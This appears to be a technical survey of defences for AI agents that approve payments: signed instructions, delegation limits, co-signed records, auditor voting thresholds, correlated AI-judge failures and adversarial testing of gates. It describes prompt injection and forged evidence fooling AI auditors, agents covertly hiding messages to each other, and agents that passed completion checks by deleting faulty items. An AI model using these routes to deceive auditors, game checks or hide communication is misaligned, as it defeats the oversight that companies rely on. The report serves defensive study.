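Kodathala's gateway applies a similar idea to people's instructions. Each message must carry a signature covering the user's identity, the session, the content, the time and a random number. The gateway rejects any message that is more than five minutes old or reuses a random number, and every tool call must refer to the latest verified message. Text in an invoice that is written as if it came from the finance director would lack her signature.

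Kodathala tried eight attack scenarios on 15 models. The fully tested models each refused between 38 and 100 percent of attacks without help, and no attack on them succeeded with the gateway in place. In a separate set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that an attacker had prompted, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

The gateway has two gaps that would matter for payments. When agents kept built-in tools that could do the same job, they used those and never contacted the gateway. A planted instruction can also succeed if it calls for an action the current user is allowed to take.

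Tokens don't protect a system once an attacker has the key that signs them. In the experiment by Safin and colleagues, the compromised Validator had that key, and only the Executor's own policy lookup stopped the forbidden tasks. This comparison was a single run on 60 tasks.

The tests did not include an attacker without the key. Such an attacker should fail at the token check, because it cannot produce a valid signature or reuse an old token. The token would then add protection wherever the policy is too permissive.

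The Executor's lookup addresses the confused deputy problem, in which a component with little authority gets a more powerful one to act for it. A forged approval can't influence the lookup, which reads only the proposed action and the data it would touch. In the main experiment, the policy copied the labels that marked each task as safe or forbidden, so perfect enforcement was unsurprising. Safin and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no forbidden task ran.

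The forged approvals bypassed the Validator's review 100 percent of the time, even when no forbidden task ran. A company that counted only wrong payments would not notice that one of its safeguards had stopped working.

### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

Agents often pass part of a job to other agents, and a permission could grow on the way. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, state the usual rule against this formally. Let C₁ be the set of actions that the first delegation permits, C₂ the set that the second permits, and so on. The authority D of the last agent must then satisfy

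> D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

The last agent may do only what every delegation in the chain allows. Suppose a manager lets the proposer pay any approved supplier up to 5,000 dollars, and the proposer lets a helper agent pay only the chair supplier, up to 2,000. If a hijacked helper passes on a permission for 10,000, the next agent can still pay only the chair supplier, and at most 2,000, because the gate applies all three limits.

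Khan and Syed separate this upper limit from what an agent may do at a particular moment. If a monitor reports that the proposer has been hijacked, the gate can refuse the helper's payments, even though the helper's token is still valid, and still let the helper read delivery notes. If the status information is missing, the gate refuses the request. Their model is not backed by measurements, and it depends on somebody noticing the hijacking.

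*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that each token should work only for the agent that received it, so that a stolen copy is useless, and that a withdrawn permission should stop working promptly. Above all, it argues that the model should not make these access decisions, because a hijacked model would then grant access.

Agents with narrow permissions can still leak information. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that when an agent may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, a check that ignores both the content and the amount of that data cannot prevent a leak. For example, a helper with permission to email the chair supplier could include a rival's prices in the message. Preventing that requires checking the message's content too.

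### Proving who delegated the work

After a wrong payment, the company needs to know which agent produced the faulty output and who gave it the task. This is harder when the agents belong to different companies, such as when the proposer asks an agent at an outside firm to confirm the supplier's bank account.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* assumes that each company's runtime, the signing keys, the registry of authorized companies' public keys, and the program that verifies the records can be trusted. The agents, the network and the answers from tools may all be hostile. A dishonest runtime could sign outputs that its agent never produced, and an attacker could enrol as a legitimate company if anyone could join the registry.

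In a simple signed chain, only the outside firm signs the record that links its work to the invoice company's request. A thief with the firm's key can therefore invent a request from the invoice company. In the co-signed design, both companies must sign the same description of the delegation, so the verifier rejects the invented request. The table shows what each design accepts when a thief has stolen one key or both.

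| Stolen key | Forgery | Signed chain | Co-signed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm's | A request that the invoice company never made | Accepts | Rejects |
| Outside firm's | A new version of the firm's own later records | Accepts | Accepts |
| Invoice company's | A changed request, after the firm has referred to the original | Rejects | Rejects |
| Both | Any delegation between the two | Accepts | Accepts |

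Co-signing requires the delegating company to be online, and the delegation fails if the company does not answer. Co-signed records added little time in a test with a live model, where tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with them and 771 without any evidence. All 30 tasks with co-signed records passed verification. The whole test ran on one computer, so it did not include the delays of a public network.

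In longer chains of agents with different owners, each agent can sign a message that contains the hash of the previous one. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* that an attacker must then forge a signature or find two messages with the same hash to change what an honest agent signed or the message it was answering.

If a link in the chain fails verification, either the sender sent a faulty message or the receiver is lying about it, and the chain can't show which. A dishonest agent can also send two receivers different versions of the same step. An auditor who sees both can prove the agent's guilt from its two signatures, but the protocol can't stop the agent from sending both versions.

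### Forged and missing entries

An attacker without a key can still flood a record with forgeries, hoping some will influence a later decision. Du and Chen (2026) prove in *Audita* that this has no effect on the verified part of a record. Their system, which divides responsibility after accidents involving agents and robots, first sorts the messages into three sets.

A message is certified if its signature is valid, the messages it cites are themselves certified, the delivery receipts agree, and its hash belongs to a batch whose combined hash the recorder has published. A message that fails any of these checks is suspect. A message is missing if the certified part of the record refers to it but nobody can find it. The lemma is that if an attacker adds messages that fail the checks, the certified and missing sets don't change, and the suspect set grows by the added messages.

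The proof has two parts. A forged message fails a check, so it is not added to the certified set. It also cannot cause a genuine message to be removed from the set, because the checks on a genuine message don't depend on messages that fail. A program that reads only certified messages therefore gives the same answer with or without the forgeries. The lemma assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two messages with the same hash, and that the recorder published the batch before the attack.

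This follows almost directly from the definitions, but a designer can easily lose the benefit, for example by letting the program read suspect messages as background. In Du and Chen's simulated incidents, forgeries never changed the verdict when it was based on the certified record, but the same forgeries caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 trials that used a copy without signatures.

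Deletions are harder to neutralise. The published hash shows that a message is missing, but not what it contained. Audita analyses the record both with and without the missing message and reports a range of possible responsibility. In 450 tests with deletions, the range always included the true value, and the system flagged every deletion. A payment gate can simply refuse payment until somebody restores the missing record.

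### What a signature leaves open

An insider with a valid key does not need to forge anything. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which such an attacker used properly signed commands to make a rule-abiding agent a real cause of the harm. The attacker succeeded every time, and every message passed verification. Audita never found the rule-abiding agent culpable, because it requires evidence that the accused agent itself broke a rule.

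A signed statement can be false even though its author is known. For example, if a hijacked proposer drafts a payment to a thief, the runtime still signs an accurate copy of that draft.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under an employee's name, but the server that issues permissions has no matching permission. The log entry is genuine, but an investigator should conclude from it only that the chat window logged a confirmation under that account. Even complete records would not show what the employee understood when confirming.

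The protocol by Laws and colleagues has the same limit, because an agent can follow it perfectly and still return a wrong answer. They added a language model for such cases, and together with the cryptographic checks it identified the responsible agent in 98 percent of attacks. A company that discovers a false report can use the signature to find which key to revoke and which earlier payments to recheck.

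## Combining several auditors when any of them may be dishonest

Some questions about a payment have no structural test. Suppose a consultant bills the company 6,000 dollars for a report on its office layout. The gate can confirm that the order exists, the amount fits and the account is registered, but no fixed program can decide whether the report covers what the company asked for. The company could have several auditors read the report and let the gate count their approvals. The payment must still pass the structural test, however many auditors approve it. But to judge the report itself, the company is relying on honesty again, because it has to assume that at most f of its n auditors are dishonest.

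### How many auditors the gate needs

Suppose the gate requires k approvals. If all f bad auditors approve a worthless report, the gate must still refuse, so k must be at least f + 1. Any f + 1 approvals include at least one from an honest auditor. The bad auditors can also attack liveness by withholding approval from a good report. Then only n − f approvals can arrive, and they have to be enough:

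> n − f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 2f + 1

To tolerate one bad auditor, the company needs three auditors and two approvals. To tolerate two, it needs five auditors and three approvals.

This assumes a single trusted gate that shows every auditor the same draft. Suppose the company instead runs a copy of the gate in each of two offices, and neither copy can rely on the other. A dishonest proposer writes two drafts for the same order, each acceptable by itself, and sends one to each office. The first auditor approves one draft, the second approves the other, and the third, who is dishonest, approves both. Each copy counts two approvals, so the company pays twice.

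To prevent this, any two groups that can release a payment must have an honest auditor in common, since an honest auditor won't approve two drafts for one order. Each copy can wait for at most n − f approvals, because the bad auditors may never answer. Two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members, and f + 1 shared members are enough to include an honest one:

> n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1

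The company needs four auditors and three approvals to tolerate one bad auditor. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published this bound for unsigned messages in 1982. They described Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors, which is why researchers call participants that may do anything "Byzantine". Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) use the same bound in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* for signed messages on networks with unpredictable delays. They explain that with fewer participants, an attacker can split the honest ones into two groups that commit to conflicting results.

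One honest approval doesn't prove that the consultant's report is good, because an honest auditor can misread it. The number f therefore has to include every auditor that is wrong about this payment, whether dishonest or mistaken. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) count this way in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, where Byzantine agents include those that follow the rules but answer wrongly. Counted this way, f changes from invoice to invoice, so the company can't look it up, and a thief who writes the invoice can raise it.

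Attackers can also exploit disagreement among honest auditors, as Xu and colleagues found in their own protocol. Eight honest agents judged whether the evidence supported a claim, and five voted "insufficient" while three voted "support". Two hostile agents also voted "support", which produced a tie that was resolved as "support" under the protocol's published tie-break rule. Five votes met the quorum, so the protocol certified the honest minority's view. The researchers fixed this with four lines of code that require a winning margin of at least one vote. A payment gate should treat a tie as a refusal.

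### Agents that have to agree among themselves

Without a trusted gate, the participants have to reach agreement themselves, and small language models do this badly in conversation. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, the agents exchanged proposals and reasons, then voted on whether to stop.

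With no hostile agents, the groups succeeded in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent and groups of sixteen in 33.3 percent. Warning that hostile agents might be present, when there were none, lowered the success rate of the larger of the two models from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. When real hostile agents joined a group of eight honest ones, the group usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number, so the attack damaged liveness much more than safety.

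Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and one hostile strategy, so today's best models may do much better. A designer doesn't need to know whether they do, because ordinary software can collect and count signed verdicts.

The software should ignore any confidence that auditors report in their verdicts. Lee and colleagues tested an earlier method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. One of seven agents was hostile and always reported full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0 percent before the agents exchanged answers to 14.3 percent afterwards. When each agent instead scored the answers it received, accuracy stayed at 69.5 percent.

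### When auditors fail together

The thresholds set how many wrong auditors the gate can tolerate, but not the probability that more will be wrong. Suppose each of three auditors wrongly approves 5 percent of bad payments, and the gate requires two approvals. If their errors are independent, exactly two approve a bad payment with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71 percent, and all three do with probability 0.05³, or 0.01 percent. The gate therefore passes about 0.7 percent of bad payments.

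Now suppose that a common cause, such as a misleading sentence in the invoice, makes all three auditors approve 3 percent of bad payments. Each auditor's overall rate is still 5 percent, so its error rate q on the other 97 percent must satisfy

> 0.03 + 0.97q = 0.05

This gives q ≈ 0.021. At least two auditors then err independently on about 0.13 percent of the remaining payments, so the total is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0013, or about 3.1 percent. More than four times as many bad payments pass, but a company that measured each auditor separately would see no change. The table also covers a larger panel.

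| Rule | Independent errors | All fail together on 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Five of nine | 0.003% | 3.0% |

With independent errors, six more auditors almost eliminate the problem. With a common cause, they save about one bad payment in a thousand.

Measurements suggest that AI judges are closer to the right-hand column. A common way to express this is to convert n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

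> effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the judges always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families reduces the correlation but leaves most of it. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

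Human programmers have the same weakness. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some inputs were hard for everybody.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* also warns against inferring too much from correlations between pairs of reviewers. Two statistical models can fit the same pairwise data but predict different failure rates for larger panels. In the paper's example, one model predicts that all nine reviewers will miss the same 4.64 percent of faults, and the other predicts 0.94 percent. A company that wants to know how often all its reviewers fail together has to test the panel as a whole.

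### Wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections

Correlations describe ordinary errors, but an attacker looks for the cases where the auditors fail together. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, therefore asks which sets of auditors one attack can fool at once. He keeps two lists. An approve-fooled set A contains auditors that an attack can make approve a bad payment, and a reject-fooled set R contains auditors that an attack can make reject a good one. With M for the set of all auditors, an approval rule can be both safe and live only if

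> A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and every R on the lists

In other words, a wrongful-approval attack and a wrongful-rejection attack must never cover all the auditors between them. If they did, an attacker could make everyone in R reject a good payment, leaving approvals only from auditors in A. A live gate would have to pay on those approvals. But another attack could make the same auditors approve a bad payment, and the gate would pay that too because the votes would be identical. If the condition holds, one rule that works is to pay unless all the approvers belong to a single approve-fooled set.

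Keeping two lists can also save auditors. Suppose b auditors are fully hostile, a others can be fooled only into approving and r others only into rejecting. The condition then becomes

> n ≥ a + r + 2b + 1

If one auditor is hostile and two more can be talked into rejecting good payments, the company needs 0 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 auditors and two approvals. A designer who counted all three as hostile would use n ≥ 2f + 1 and require seven auditors and four approvals.

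Zanolini tested whether AI auditors fail in these two ways. The task was to approve supplier payments, and the evidence came from three sources: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier and the supplier's web portal. Each of four small models read each source separately, making twelve auditors. Every auditor also read a note in which the paying agent justified the payment. Attackers could plant text in that note or in one source, or replace a source's account number or amount. Zanolini drew the hypotheses from a pilot and fixed them before the main study, which tested them on 6,560 new cases.

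Every attack that reliably caused wrongful approvals came through a source, and it fooled only the auditors that read that source. Text planted in the justification could not reliably cause wrongful approvals, even when it was optimised against a particular model. Wrongful rejections were much easier to cause. A false warning in the justification could make auditors from several model families reject a correct payment, whichever source they read. These attacks stopped working when Zanolini hid the justification from the auditors.

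Stronger models resisted persuasion better, but they were no better at resisting false evidence. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the planted instructions in all but one case, but like the small models, they approved a fraudulent payment when the source they were given contained the thief's details. DeepSeek-V3.2, also a large model, rejected 45 percent of the correct payments that the justification notes targeted.

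Based on these results, Zanolini proposed a simple rule that allows payment when the approving auditors have read at least two different sources between them. In the main study, this rule blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, compared with 7.4 percent for the best vote-counting rule and 57.1 percent for a simple majority. The two-source rule and the best vote-counting rule both let through 0.1 percent of frauds. Most of the cases involved an attack, so a company should not expect these rates on an ordinary day. The rule also suits a zero-trust gate because the runtime decides which source each auditor receives, so the gate can count the sources from its own records.

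The rule failed the hardest test, in which one note made ten of the twelve auditors reject correct payments. The two that still approved both read the invoice. A forged invoice could have made the same two approve a fraud, so no rule for combining those twelve could block fraud under one attack and still approve correct payments under the other. Adding a fixed program as a thirteenth auditor solved this. The program compared the payment with the company's supplier record, and notes could not affect its decision. The approvals then came from two sources, the invoice and the supplier record, even under the worst attack in the study.

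Zanolini concedes that if every source were a table with the same fields, three such programs would be enough without AI auditors. AI auditors are useful when somebody has to read a source, such as the consultant's report. But the study measured only payments whose correct answer could be confirmed from records, and Zanolini expects the results to apply less well to matters of judgement. The company could still give one auditor the consultant's report, another the original request and a third the minutes of the meetings, so that one false document cannot mislead all three.

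### Paying auditors to be honest

*TRUST* requires each auditor to put down a deposit, and a piece of work passes if auditors who put down about two-thirds of the total deposits approve it. The auditors first submit a hash of their vote and reveal the vote later, so they can't copy each other. An auditor that agrees with the final result earns a reward, and one that disagrees may lose part of its deposit. *TRUST* proves that, under certain conditions, honest auditors almost always profit, hostile ones almost always lose money, and valid work rarely fails. It claims to guarantee correct results even if 30 percent of participants are hostile.

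The proof in *TRUST* assumes that auditors' errors are independent, which the measurements of AI judges contradict. It also assumes that only human participants can be hostile, never AI auditors, and the worked figures put hostile humans at 10 percent at most. *TRUST* mentions correlated errors as a possible extension and recommends auditors from different model families.

Its definition of a correct vote is a bigger problem. The right answer is usually unknown, so the system rewards agreement with the consensus. If a common cause misleads four of five auditors with equal deposits, the four earn 6 units each in the paper's example, while the one that noticed the error may lose 8. An auditor that wants to make money should therefore predict the others' votes. The theorem's safety guarantee also limits only how often valid work fails, which this report calls a liveness guarantee, and sets no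 limit on how often bad work passes.

The paper also gives the wrong success rate for a panel of five human experts that needs four correct votes. Each expert has a 10 percent chance of being hostile and otherwise a 30 percent chance of error, so each votes correctly with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. At least four of the five will therefore vote correctly about 39 percent of the time, not 84.7 percent as the paper states. A company that copied this design would reject most of its valid work at that stage.

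### Fixed checks beside AI auditors

Another approach gives the AI auditors less to decide. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) checks the work of AI agents that run experiments and write research reports. Fixed programs first look for problems such as a reported number that appears in no log. An AI auditor with read-only access then examines the code, logs and report. The system approves the work only if both the programs and the auditor do, so the auditor can't overrule a failed check.

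They tried this on sixteen finished projects, seven of which had serious defects.

| Checks used | Defective projects blocked | Sound projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks alone | 5 of 7 | 7 of 9 |
| Best AI auditor alone (Codex) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
| Both together | 7 of 7 | 7 of 9 |

In this sample, the fixed checks caught nothing that the best auditor missed, and they blocked two sound projects. They saved money because they ran in milliseconds without a model. Yang and colleagues recommend using only the most reliable fixed checks to block work and passing the other warnings to the AI auditor. But nobody in this test was trying to deceive the auditor. If somebody did deceive it, the fixed checks would still apply. The sample is also very small, and the researchers had seen these projects before they finished writing the checks.

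The two layers can also miss the same defect. One program divided its errors by the wrong sample size. No fixed check covered this mistake, and Claude Sonnet missed it in all six attempts.

*VeriLoop* adds a rule for milestone reviews, in which several AI reviewers work in parallel. If a reviewer votes to approve but also lists a blocker, meaning a problem that should stop the work, the software overrides the approval. This addresses the weakness Strange Loop Canon observed, where an auditor notices missing evidence and approves anyway. In the invoice team, each report would have a separate field for blockers. If an auditor entered "no delivery note" there and then approved the payment, the gate would count the report as a rejection. The gate doesn't have to interpret the objection, because it only checks whether the field is empty. A dishonest auditor can avoid the rule by leaving the field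 blank.

### Grading how independent an audit is

A company that buys an audit needs to know how independent the audit is before relying on it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes three grades, each from 0 to 3, with the lowest becoming the grade of the whole audit.

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review their own work. | An outside party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access. |
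| What does it share with the agent it audits? | The same model, tools and hosting | No AI component, and a separate route to the data |
| Who could have altered the evidence? | The audited agent, because the evidence is its own account | Nobody, unless they break the protected hardware that produced it |

An auditor's overall grade is its lowest grade, because an attacker needs only one weakness. A regulator's auditor that uses the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account gets 0, no matter how strong its legal powers are. If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

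Suppose the invoice company's three auditors belong to the same department, run on the proposer's model and read a signed log whose hashes go to outside accountants. They score 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 2 for evidence, so the audit gets 0, the lowest of the three. Moving the auditors to another vendor's model and tools would raise the shared-components score to 2 and the audit's score to 1. After that, only a change in who controls the auditors would raise the audit's score further.

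The proposal also estimates how often different audits would find and report a fault that the agent had missed. In the worst case, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family reports 8.9 percent of such faults. An internal team with a different model, a fixed checking program and tamper-evident records reports 51.6 percent. The estimates use assumed inputs rather than measured ones, so they show only what follows from those assumptions. On these estimates, hiring an outside firm is a poor substitute for changing the model.

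The same calculation shows that a single overall grade can mislead. The internal team gets grade 1 and fails the proposed minimum for high-risk systems, yet it finds more faults than an audit that scores 2 on everything, which reports 45.8 percent of them. A buyer should therefore read all three scores. None of them measures whether a log is complete, and a genuine log can still stop halfway through the month.

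### Whether auditors would collude

The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic about combining untrusted AI systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks when systems far more capable than humans would benefit from jointly deceiving people. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar participants that talk freely, meet repeatedly and can succeed even if some refuse to join. It is harder among many participants that have different histories and opposed goals, exchange little information and make one-off decisions, and hardest when a single defector can expose the plan.

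Drexler adds that good engineering tends to create these conditions anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will have several systems compete to propose them and others compete to find faults. Limited communication makes a large system easier to manage, and models that don't change between tasks can't build a relationship across them. He concludes that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among individually untrustworthy systems.

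This is a good argument against assuming that all AI systems will automatically take the same side, but it concerns only deliberate cooperation. Auditors can also fail together without cooperating. The judges in the correlation studies didn't need to exchange messages to make the same mistakes, and Zanolini's auditors, which came from different developers, approved the same fraud when they read the same forged record. Limiting communication doesn't prevent these failures, and different roles help only if the auditors also have different evidence.

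His conditions also have drawbacks. A single defector can stop a bad payment only if any one auditor can block it, and the company must then deal with the false alarms this rule produces. Limits on communication are also hard to enforce. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites research in which agents hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking output. That channel is much narrower if the auditors' reports go only to the gate and no auditor reads another's, though the invoice still reaches all of them.

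## Testing the gate

Reading a gate's code is a poor way to find out whether it works. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested gates that decide whether an agent has finished a job, such as balancing a ledger or completing a contract. All the gates were fixed code without a language model. They found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and were already in use. One gate approved a ledger if debits equalled credits and every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction.

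They call this fault vacuity, meaning that a check passes because the thing it should examine is missing. Reviewers overlook it because every line of the code is correct. The chair gate would have the same fault if it required only that every delivery note carry a valid signature, since an order with no delivery notes meets that rule. It avoids this by requiring at least one signed note.

### A test with known answers

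A test starts with a written claim, because evidence for one claim may have no bearing on another. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) lists each claim about a system with its evidence, a verdict and the limits of that verdict. In one of the paper's attacks, the system bypassed its gate, but the other checks still passed because they didn't depend on it. For the chair gate, a testable claim could be that it pays only the registered account, whereas nobody can test the claim that it is "secure".

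The tester then needs payments whose right answer is known. *Veritas* (2026), a system for building and testing programs that check agents' work, derives such cases from a correct solution.

| Case | Chair example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 4,000 dollars to the registered account, with a signed delivery note | Pay |
| Nothing done | An empty draft | Refuse |
| Near miss | 4,000.01 dollars, or an account number with one wrong digit | Refuse |
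| Harmless variant | The correct draft with its fields in a different order | Pay |

Each rule needs its own near misses, just as Philipp planted a separate class of defect for each of the farm's safeguards. The harmless cases are equally important because only they test liveness.

The right answers for the test have to come from outside the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues label each file before the gate runs, according to the damage they do to a correct file. If a tester instead discarded every damaged file that the gate accepted, assuming the damage was harmless, the measured rate of wrongful passes would be zero however bad the gate was.

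Test labels can still be wrong. One test author changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled the result a mismatch. The gate correctly accepted it. Anyone who trusted the label would have changed a gate that already worked.

The results should include two rates: the share of bad cases the gate wrongly passes and the share of good cases it wrongly refuses. If a gate passes 2 of 200 bad drafts and refuses 8 of 100 good ones, the rates are 1 and 8 percent. A single figure of 10 errors in 300 would hide the difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported the rate of wrongful refusals as "not measured" instead of zero for a test set that contained no good cases.

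Cases without a verdict also belong in the report. At one stage, 84 of the researchers' 233 cases ended with a message that the gate could not run, usually because the damaged file was empty or malformed. These cases dropped out of the count, and the remaining results looked perfect.

### Defects that nobody thought of

Planted defects test only the failures that somebody has imagined. If the gate's author also writes the defects, most will be ones the author had in mind while writing the gate. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore had a program damage files without access to the gates' code. They also showed five AI agents each task's instructions, but not its gate, and asked them to defeat the task's purpose. The agents exposed 16 defects. In three unrelated tasks, they got past the gate by deleting a faulty item instead of correcting it.

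After repairs, the gates accepted none of the 171 files that the program had damaged by emptying them or filling them with junk. The researchers then froze the gates and tested them on 60 files damaged by a new program, which kept each file's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of them, or 23.3 percent. A gate approved a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings with nothing under them. The researchers had already fixed this fault in one gate but not in three similar ones.

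The earlier zero showed only that the repairs had dealt with one set of defects. A company should therefore use one set while repairing the gate and have other people write a different set to run after the last repair.

The researchers damaged only the files that agents produce, and tests of this kind can't expose errors in the software around the gate. Two AI auditors that had not written this software found three such errors. In one, the log was supposed to record independently which gate had made a decision, but it used the identity that the gate itself supplied.

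### How to read a zero

Suppose the chair gate refuses all 200 bad drafts in a test. If its true rate of wrongful passes is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

> (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0149

The gate's true rate could therefore still be about 1.5 percent. When a test finds no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30. It also advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they accept a result of zero. To show that fewer than one bad draft in 1,000 gets through, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful pass.

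Those trials must be independent. If all 200 drafts have one wrong digit in the account number and differ only in the supplier's name, they all test the same comparison. The gate always treats the same kind of input the same way, so the drafts are closer to one trial than to 200.

### An opponent who adapts

Even 200 independent trials bound the error rate only for drafts like those in the test, and a thief chooses which drafts to send. Suppose the gate misreads an unusual way of writing an amount that appears in one draft in a million. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a thief who discovers it can use it every time.

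Defences against prompt injection can look stronger than they are when tested only against fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that changed in response to each result. On one small model, the strongest attack's success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7 to 41.8 percent when the attacks adapted. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that most defences that stopped a fixed attack did much worse against newly generated ones. Some defences also interfered with ordinary work, and one lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score on it from 70.2 to 45.6 percent.

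*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from models and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter written in ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for gates, although guarding a few known secrets is a narrower job than judging payments.

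A fair test should give the attacker the gate's code, the reasons for each refusal and many attempts. NIST found that repeated attempts may give more realistic results. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker with 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If even a strong attacker fails, the gate may still be unsafe, because the test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) puts it.

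### A faulty gate or missing rules

When a bad action gets through, the cause may be the gate or the rules it enforces. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested a gate for an agent that manages files. The rules set conditions for each action, for example that the file is in a permitted folder or that the agent has made fewer than five deletions. The gate uses the proof checker Lean to confirm that the conditions hold.

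Koomullil first intended to plant instructions in the material the agent read. The agent's model, GPT-5, ignored them more than 95 percent of the time, which left the gate with almost nothing to stop. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's work, so the results measure the gate alone.

| Gate | Unsafe actions blocked | Permitted deletions and similar actions refused |
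|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Rules checked with Lean | 12 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

Koomullil set a target of 95 percent before the test, and the Lean gate reached only 67 percent. But none of the six actions that got through broke a declared rule. Five were deletions within the allowance, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion in the same series. The other moved a recently changed file, and the rules for moving files contained no check on a file's age.

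The remedy depends on whether the action broke a written rule. If it did, somebody has to repair the gate or the data it reads. If it didn't, either the rules are incomplete or the tester was wrong to call the action unsafe. The five deletions could be a case of incomplete rules or of tester error, since a company that allows five deletions has arguably permitted each of them. Stopping the chair gate from paying 4,000 dollars on a 3,200-dollar invoice would take a new rule that compares the two amounts, not better code.

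Koomullil also gives a more favourable figure, 12 of 13, which leaves out the five deletions, but still records the target as missed. This is right, because a tester who is allowed to drop cases after seeing the results can make almost any gate look good. The zero in the last column is also weak evidence, because with only six trials the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 39 percent.

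### The gate and the system around it

A gate can follow complete rules perfectly and still act on false evidence. *Hallucination as Exploit* tests its gate for this problem. The gate relies on evidence from separate programs that read a web page's code, the text in images, and the page description that screen readers use.

The researchers attacked these programs in 15 ways, with 100 cases each, and the gate wrongly allowed 15 percent of the 1,500 actions. They then made four repairs and ran 1,700 cases of 17 kinds, including some new variants, and the gate allowed none of them.

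The paper calculates an upper limit of 0.22 percent from this zero, but the 1,700 cases were hardly independent. Each kind of attack fooled the program it targeted either in all 100 cases or in none. If each kind counts as one trial, the upper limit is about 16 percent. The researchers also designed the repairs in response to attacks in the same test, so new attacks might expose other gaps, as they did in Bhardwaj and colleagues' gates.

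*Hallucination as Exploit* distinguishes the safety of the gate from the safety of the whole system. The gate is safe by design, in that it refuses any action without accepted evidence for all the required facts. The system can still fail in three ways, and the chance that it allows an action on the strength of an unsupported claim is at most the sum of their probabilities:

> P(wrongful pass) ≤ P(a required fact is missing from the rules) + P(something bypasses the gate) + the sum of P(false evidence) over the unsupported facts

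Suppose the first probability is 1 percent and the second 0.1 percent, and the action depends on two unsupported facts, each with a 0.5 percent chance of false evidence. The limit is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.1 percent, even though the gate's logic is flawless.

The paper measures some of these risks separately. When GPT-5.4 wrote the lists of required facts for 12 new tools, it found only 46 percent of the 50 conditions that experts had listed, or 88 percent under a looser comparison. The lists were complete after attack tests and a final correction by an expert. In another test, attackers who could rename or remove fields in the data got 428 of 600 bad actions through. They would need control of the company's own systems to change the fields this way.

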